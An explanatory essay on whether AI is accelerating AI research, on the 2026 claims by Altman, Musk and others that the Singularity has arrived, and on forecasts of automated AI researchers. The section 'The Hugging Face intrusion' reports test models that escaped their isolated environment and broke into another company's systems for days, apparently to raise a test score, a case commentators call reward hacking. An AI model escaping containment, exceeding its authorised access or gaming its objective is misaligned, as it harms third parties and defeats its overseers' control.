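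In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat, which would mean that better models weren't yet doing noticeably more of the company's research. OpenAI's November series rises clearly, which weakens Naam's reading. The series doesn't quite refute his reading, because it may not cover the same tasks and its mix of tasks isn't fixed.

### Whether people work faster

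METR ran the best-known controlled test of whether AI speeds people up. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it.

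The tools in that experiment are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about tools in 2026. The mistaken beliefs are still relevant, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but reported in February that the spread of AI had made productivity on individual tasks harder to measure. Random assignment can only compare tasks that programmers are willing to do with or without AI. If they hold back tasks they would hate to do without it, the experiment misses the cases in which AI may help most.

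Surveys avoid that problem but have others. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speedup from code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But in every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output.

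The result depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That is doubtful, since people may ask for code that is much less valuable once it is very easy to get. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average, in informal Slack polls, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate had doubled in a few months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

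If AI makes 44% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets only about 1.7 times faster. Waiting for people is one likely bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude's sessions are idle around 80% of the time because a person has yet to respond.

The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the team figure means that six people with agents are worth about ten without them, again a speedup of about 1.7. This is still a self-report, but asking people about a trade probably makes them think harder than asking them to estimate a speedup.

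### Whether the models improve faster

Measurements of the models themselves don't depend on how productive people feel. The most detailed are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Before the assessment, they thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

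Most of the METR staff on the project now think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

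The estimate depends on how the tests are analysed and which companies' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

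Much of the evidence also comes from models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the newest internal models are included, but outsiders have to rely on scores for those models that they can't reproduce.

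METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If 80% means four fifths of the extra speed, a company moving at twice its old pace would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.7.

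METR's figure of two is for all causes together, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's findings. Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

The two accounts still differ in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR also found interviews and surveys consistent with AI alone causing a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section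 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody outside the two organisations can fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster too.

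The comparable figure for OpenAI is much smaller. iXBT reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, and an average that goes back to August 2025 could hide a recent change.

### More work, faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

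These measurements clearly show that AI is doing more of the work of AI research. This doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because the extra work might go into unnecessary experiments or wait for human review. OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to grow as fast as its measures of activity. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, but it covers only one company and about one year.

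For AI progress to keep accelerating without new staff or chips, better AI would have to add research capacity faster than further improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that this feedback wasn't yet strong enough.

A rough estimate using Chan and colleagues' values, with a returns ratio of 1.39, is that each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise total research input by about 65% to keep progress from slowing down. Under full automation, each doubling would raise the input by 100%, but the increase is smaller while people still do part of the work. If it were only 20%, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

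METR's estimate for Anthropic can't show which side of that line the company is on, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months and sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its staff aren't confident in that assessment, and they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more data.

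A company could also get one large speedup as AI takes over the tasks it does well, and then stay at the new pace because people still have to do the rest. If Anthropic's pace settled at twice its old rate, each year would bring what used to be two years of progress. That would be a major change, but an intelligence explosion would require that much progress in months or less.

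## Claims in 2026 that the Singularity has begun

In 2026, some heads of AI companies publicly claimed much more than a doubled pace of improvement at one company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said outright that the Singularity had arrived. Neither defined it, so readers have to infer from the wording which prediction each meant.

### The statements

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) contains the earliest claim in the table. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the statements from March to July 2026, and Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes the last one.

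| Date | Speaker | Statement | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Accelerating change, despite the black hole vocabulary |
| 23 March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI effectively exists already (paraphrase) | None, since AGI is a different milestone |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear, but the event is still ahead |
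| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Accelerating change, if he meant what his essay describes |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" | Emergence of superintelligence |

In his essay, Altman borrows the event horizon from Vinge's school but doesn't treat it as a limit on prediction. He forecasts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that intelligence and energy will become abundant. His picture is much closer to Kurzweil's, since he describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" on which "the singularity happens bit by bit".

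He is also more careful about the mechanism than his opening line suggests. Researchers already use AI to find new insights and build better AI. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says it isn't the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. Doing a decade's research in a year or a month would be an intelligence explosion, but he says only that this might happen.

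Huang and Hassabis claimed less than the headlines implied. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang later dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up". Hassabis called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal.

Musk's July post is the hardest to interpret. He soon repeated the claim and, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, gave the reason that "AI is already superhuman at many things." But Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in the 1990s, and having more such skills doesn't by itself meet any of the usual definitions. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that Musk expected AI to overtake the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years and thought people might completely lose control of it within ten. If he held those views in July, he can't have meant either event by "the Singularity".

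### The Riemann proof and Musk's November claim

Musk's November post came two days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk was answering a joke about the hypothesis, and that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post.

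Early reports called the proof unverified. Alpöge had published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library soon confirmed it. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) puts the proof at about 17.4 million lines and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true.

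Musk's claim is at least clear enough to test. Superintelligence has to cover nearly all cognitive tasks, and the proof is extraordinary evidence about only one of them. Alpöge also guided the work, although he said Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He judged AI by its breadth of ability and speed of learning, asking how superintelligence could exist when no car can drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

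LeCun's examples can be challenged. People replied that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry passengers. Driving and handling objects are also partly physical skills, so a system could fail at them and still be superintelligent in the cognitive sense. But he is right that success in one field doesn't show ability in others, especially when a computer can check the answers in that field.

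Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same proof. He thinks the methods behind it should extend to anything that can be reliably tested, including making AI better at making AI. He compares this to a company having enriched a large amount of uranium, though not yet to weapons grade. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar argument on 22 November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang wrote that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

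Both men were describing something still to come, and Wang wrote "arriving" where Musk wrote "arrived". Experimentation may also be a larger obstacle than Wang's list suggests. A computer can check a proof without training a new model, but testing a new training method may take a large share of a company's chips for weeks. The estimates of computing bottlenecks differed on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

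### What the sceptics tested for

Business Insider asked several researchers whether Altman's podcast remark was right, and Shivam reports their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it, because a month earlier Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

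Russell's test is whether AI is doing AI research, which is close to the right question for an intelligence explosion. But an explosion ultimately depends on how much faster the research goes, and doubling its pace isn't enough.

Others set a stricter condition, that AI must be able to improve itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, argue that today's models can't do this because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use them. Bostrom told Business Insider that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they lack continual learning. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

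AI systems do have this weakness, but a self-improvement loop doesn't require a model to learn as it works. A model with fixed weights can write code and run experiments for its successor, and the successor's training then preserves the gain. Fixed weights make the loop slower because each round requires more training. Riemer and Peter also describe Vinge's definition too narrowly, since his 1993 essay didn't require machines to improve themselves.

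In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) raises a form of the objection that is harder to answer. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of their own machinery. For example, AlphaEvolve has proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. But he argues that people still direct such work, and that improving separate components is very different from a process that sustains itself. He notes that chemists, similarly, have made many of the ingredients of life but haven't assembled a living cell from them. The analogy explains why partial successes may not combine into a self-sustaining process, but it doesn't show that they won't. Improvement that still involves people could also become fast enough to matter.

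Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from whoever sets their objectives. Even if he is right, a machine told to design a better machine doesn't need to want anything to do it, so the objection doesn't affect Good's argument. It matters more for a Singularity in which machines pursue their own ends.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more systematic. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that nobody making the claim had defined it, and then tries several definitions himself:

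- People haven't merged with AI through brain implants, which is Kurzweil's version.
- Technology hasn't grown beyond human control, because people could still switch the systems off.
- The future hasn't become impossible to foresee.
- AI isn't far beyond every expert, as Good's definition requires. Marcus had drawn up ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and by his count AI could do two at most.

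Marcus also points to companies that are rehiring staff after boasting that AI had let them cut jobs. This is evidence against a transformed economy, but only weak evidence about the pace of AI research. His count of two dates from the summer, before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, and may now be too low. Even so, he thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer description.

Bostrom raised a different difficulty by comparing the Singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special at the time, although they can no longer return. If the Singularity is similar, the fact that daily life feels normal is not a good reason to rule out a crossing, but Altman can't have noticed one either.

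In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says that people could identify the Singularity only in hindsight. Every point on an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. Altman makes the same observation about the curve in his essay, but uses it to explain why living through the Singularity would feel manageable.

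### The Hugging Face intrusion

One person Business Insider asked, James Barrat, did agree with Altman. Barrat, an author who has warned about advanced AI for years, cited an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to do better on the test. According to Shivam, Hugging Face's investigation found about 17,600 separate actions over several days. Barrat took the incident to mean that AI had already "slipped from our control".

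Most commentators gave the incident a more ordinary explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called it reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers didn't intend. He noted that the agents never stopped pursuing a high score. Riemer and Peter blamed OpenAI's security governance, and objected that talk of an agent "going rogue" excuses the engineers. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that the test environment wasn't properly isolated, and LeCun also blamed leaky test environments (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Marcus called the incident a drill, because a person at OpenAI had launched it and the usual safeguards would have stopped it.

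These explanations are compatible with one another and with part of Barrat's. Agents can pursue a high score because that is their task, escape because the isolation is poor, and still spend several days doing things their operators never authorised. Reward hacking isn't especially reassuring either, since a system can cause harm outside its scope without having goals of its own. But the loss of control was temporary. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that OpenAI was still able to shut the models down.

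The intrusion is good evidence that capable agents can be unreliable, but weak evidence of a Singularity on almost any definition. Breaking into a company's systems didn't make the agents better at building AI, so it wasn't a step in a self-improvement loop. Their persistence shows some capability, but only in one field. Jackson would count an escape as part of the Singularity if the AI also set its own goals and could sustain itself, but he saw no sign of either.

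### How much weight the testimony deserves

Altman can see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders can't, so his opinion deserves some weight on what OpenAI's systems can do. It deserves less on whether those abilities amount to the Singularity, because that depends on what he means by the word. Others with similar access describe the situation differently. Hassabis places the Singularity in the future, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

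Musk's record is another reason for caution. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he made this forecast in April 2024, and Marcus traces his talk of the Singularity back to 2017. Someone who announces an event for years may eventually be right, but the announcement is then weak evidence of when the event happened.

The speakers also have money at stake, because their companies need investors to believe that AI will soon be worth enormous sums. Axios describes new companies raising large amounts to pursue self-improving AI. Crowcroft accuses Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The Riemann announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock market debut. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied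 any connection. A computer's check of the proof doesn't depend on his motives.

Commercial interest doesn't fully explain these claims, however. Musk's November post celebrated a competitor's work, although Giella (2026) notes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he was promoting SpaceX's own AI plans on the same day. Wang warned that humanity might lose control of a technology on which Meta is spending heavily. That would be an odd way to advertise the technology unless the warning mainly convinces people of its power. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has his own AI company, AMI Labs, and Marcus has staked much of his reputation on doubting such claims.

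The declarations are easiest to defend if "Singularity" is used in Axios's sense, the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution". METR's findings from Anthropic's internal data support that weaker claim better than anything Altman or Musk said. But the claim describes only recursive self-improvement, which need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

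## Forecasts and surveys

Most forecasters still place the decisive events in the future, with dates ranging from early 2027 to mid-century. Hardly any of these dates are for "the Singularity" itself. Forecasters usually pick a milestone that is easier to recognise, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, and each milestone fits only some definitions of the Singularity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses a ladder of four milestones:

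- An Automated Coder is so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.
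- Superintelligence is the fourth and last.

The group's dates in the table come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November.

Surveys usually ask about something broader. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the research group AI Impacts, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Users of the forecasting site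 Metaculus predict when an AI system will pass fixed sets of tests.

| Forecaster | When and how | Milestone | Central date | Condition | Definition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026, model and judgement | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Recursive self-improvement |
| Halstead | As above | Automated Coder | January 2029 | As above | As above |
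| Lifland | As above | Automated Coder | January 2030 | As above | As above |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, several extrapolations and a model | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Intelligence explosion |
| OpenAI | Company target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast | Intelligence explosion |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026, tentative extrapolation | Automation of AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue | Recursive self-improvement |
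| Metaculus | July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The tests as written | Almost none |
| Metaculus | July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | The tests as written | A step towards superintelligence |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026, survey | AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | A step towards superintelligence |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026, survey | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | A step towards superintelligence |
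| AI researchers | 2023, survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Kurzweil's transformation of human life |

Some of these dates are compatible even though they are decades apart. A superhuman researcher could exist in 2027 while high-level machine intelligence was still twenty years away, because high-level machine intelligence also requires machines that do physical work, such as repairing pipes, for less than a person charges. An Automated Coder could also arrive without an intelligence explosion if choosing and running experiments remained slow. No row directly concerns Vinge's event horizon, which is a claim about what people could predict after the milestone.

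### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the first of the AI Futures model's three stages, AI takes over coding. In August, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate when this would happen, based on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers). They prefer uplift because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

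An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of the method tracks the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that this excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

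The inputs are uncertain, but changing them moves the date less than one might expect. If engineers were working only 1.2 times as fast, the upper figure from METR's February experiment, the same calculation gives May 2029. If uplift was 2 but the excess doubled every 3.5 months, a rate that Lifland and colleagues derive from Anthropic's staff surveys, it gives November 2027. A larger error would come from wrongly assuming that the trend continues at all.

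The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them. An AI that coded perfectly but had poor taste would waste a company's chips on bad ideas. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland both assumed that the best researchers' taste was about four times as valuable as a median researcher's. An AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher once its taste and other research skills are good enough that human researchers no longer add much.

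In the third stage, the automated researchers build better AI, which does better research. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns ratio. Until August, the group assumed that each software improvement took effect immediately. It then added the time needed to train a new model with the improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. This is consistent with Ord's argument about generation times.

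The published forecasts also contain a good deal of judgement, including two reasonable adjustments that don't come from the model's equations. Halstead suspected that the model still left out some slow steps, so he gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts. Lifland made the later stages faster, mainly because AI might also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy.

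### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published in April 2025. The scenario has an intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the time the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's own median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028.

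Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later because AI could arrive only a little before the most likely year but decades after it. Those late possibilities make the median later without changing which year is most likely.

The next table gives their medians for an Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main change |
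|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, with smaller speedups before full automation of coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster, and an impressive Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as methods |

The December model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Newspapers treated this as a retreat. *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), an article on the Romanian site HotNews.ro citing the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the coding forecast about a year and a half earlier, reversing part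 of the delay.

In November the group revised its forecasts again, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take the report to imply that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Much of the December delay had rested on the assumption that AI would speed up research only modestly before it fully automated coding, and that assumption now looked wrong.

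Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Several calculations support the new date. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if it has to match a speedup of 1.7 in November, and a later date if it also has to match one of 1.2 in May. The agreement between these calculations is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same company's data.

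The group published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It listed several possible reasons why its August model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. A surprise that large is a good reason to abandon the old date, but until someone explains it, the new date depends on a model that has just failed an important test.

Other people changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

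Paul Christiano, long associated with the slow-takeoff view, now expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Because those odds are below one in two, the estimate is not a median forecast of 2027.

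### What the surveys measured

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so this gives very roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and a 50% chance by a somewhat later date. A majority might also take years to accept that a system qualifies as AGI.

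The two Metaculus dates depend on the details of the tests. The weaker test includes an old video game and a school mathematics exam. The stronger one requires, among other things, the system to use a robot to assemble a model car from instructions. A system that had automated all of AI research could still fail this test, so the assembly requirement is part of the reason for the four-year gap between the dates.

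Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. But when Grace and colleagues asked instead about the full automation of all occupations, the date for even odds was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from the wording. It would be unwise to treat either date as a firm belief among researchers.

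Some of the researchers in the same survey also assessed the intelligence-explosion argument. In the version they read, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third considered it likely. They answered in 2023, when AI agents could do almost none of the research work that companies now measure.

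### Companies' targets

The best-known target is OpenAI's: an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced this internal goal in October 2025, and HotNews.ro notes that he also said the company might completely fail to reach it. OpenAI's claim to have met its previous goal, an AI research intern, is some evidence that it can meet this one.

Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to hand over all of AI research and development to AI agents between 2027 and 2028. They count the handover as complete only when agents also review the work, set the direction and approve the major decisions. The forecast therefore depends partly on what companies allow agents to do. A company could have a fully capable system and still keep people in charge, so the handover could come later than the capability, or never.

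Chan and colleagues' date of mid-2028 concerns ability alone. They call the extrapolations behind it tentative, but a rough calculation gives the same date. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks at an 80% success rate. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take until July 2028. The calculation assumes that success on METR's neatly defined tasks carries over to real research.

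Announcing a target date also influences the outcome, because a company will direct staff and chips towards that date and may be tempted to define success generously when it arrives. By early 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, and each company was raising or spending enormous sums on that expectation.

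### Why the dates differ by decades

Definitions explain some of the spread, but not the widest disagreement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, since it has to match the very best experts, not just beat the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures forecast gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the institute's experts chose 2050. Part of the difference arises because the experts answered before METR's report appeared and the AI Futures forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown. But a gap of more than twenty years on nearly the same question also reflects a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

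The main question is probably whether research gains compound. If they do, the later milestones follow quickly once AI can do research, and an error in dating the first milestone shifts all the others by about the same amount. If the gains fade because ideas get harder to find, people have to wait for each missing ability separately, and those waits add up. In the November update, a simple model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

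They also disagree about reliability. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from real work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

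Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the work might finish up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the estimates are still three to four times too long. That is about two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace, which would delay the fast forecasts but not refute them.

Naam's better argument is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, eight months is far too short an allowance. AI Futures can reply that agents may speed up research even if they often need help, and that METR measured the models' improvement directly. Naam answers that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of that improvement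 to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, AI's own contribution is smaller than 1.7, and the case for 2027 is weaker.

Slow adoption in the wider economy pushes the forecasts further apart. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that enormous inertia in the real world will delay complete social change. Such a delay matters for the date of Kurzweil's Singularity, but it is hardly a reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher only in the 2040s.

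### The forecasters' record

The oldest dated prediction still open is Vinge's, made in 1993, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, as most people in 1993 would have expected, and the window closes in four years. A superhuman researcher in 2027 would support the prediction, while AGI in 2050 would put it off by two decades. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century has failed.

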